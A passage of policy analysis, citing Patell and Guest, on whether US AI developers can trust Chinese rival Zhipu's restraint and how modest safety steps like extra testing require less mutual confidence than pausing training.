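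Any such evidence would become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest discuss how the American government could reassure its rivals, but two of the problems they identify also apply to companies. A party may behave well only while it is weak, and its aims may change when its leaders do. Zhipu's conduct while it is four months behind is therefore an uncertain guide to what it would do if it had the best model in the world.

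China also has to be able to recognize American restraint. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they may discount one company's pause unless the US government supports it.

A developer can take a small step without being certain that a rival will keep its promise. Patell and Guest argue that a modest rise in a rival's confidence can be enough to change its decision. An American developer likewise needs much less confidence in Zhipu to spend four weeks on testing than to stop training new models.
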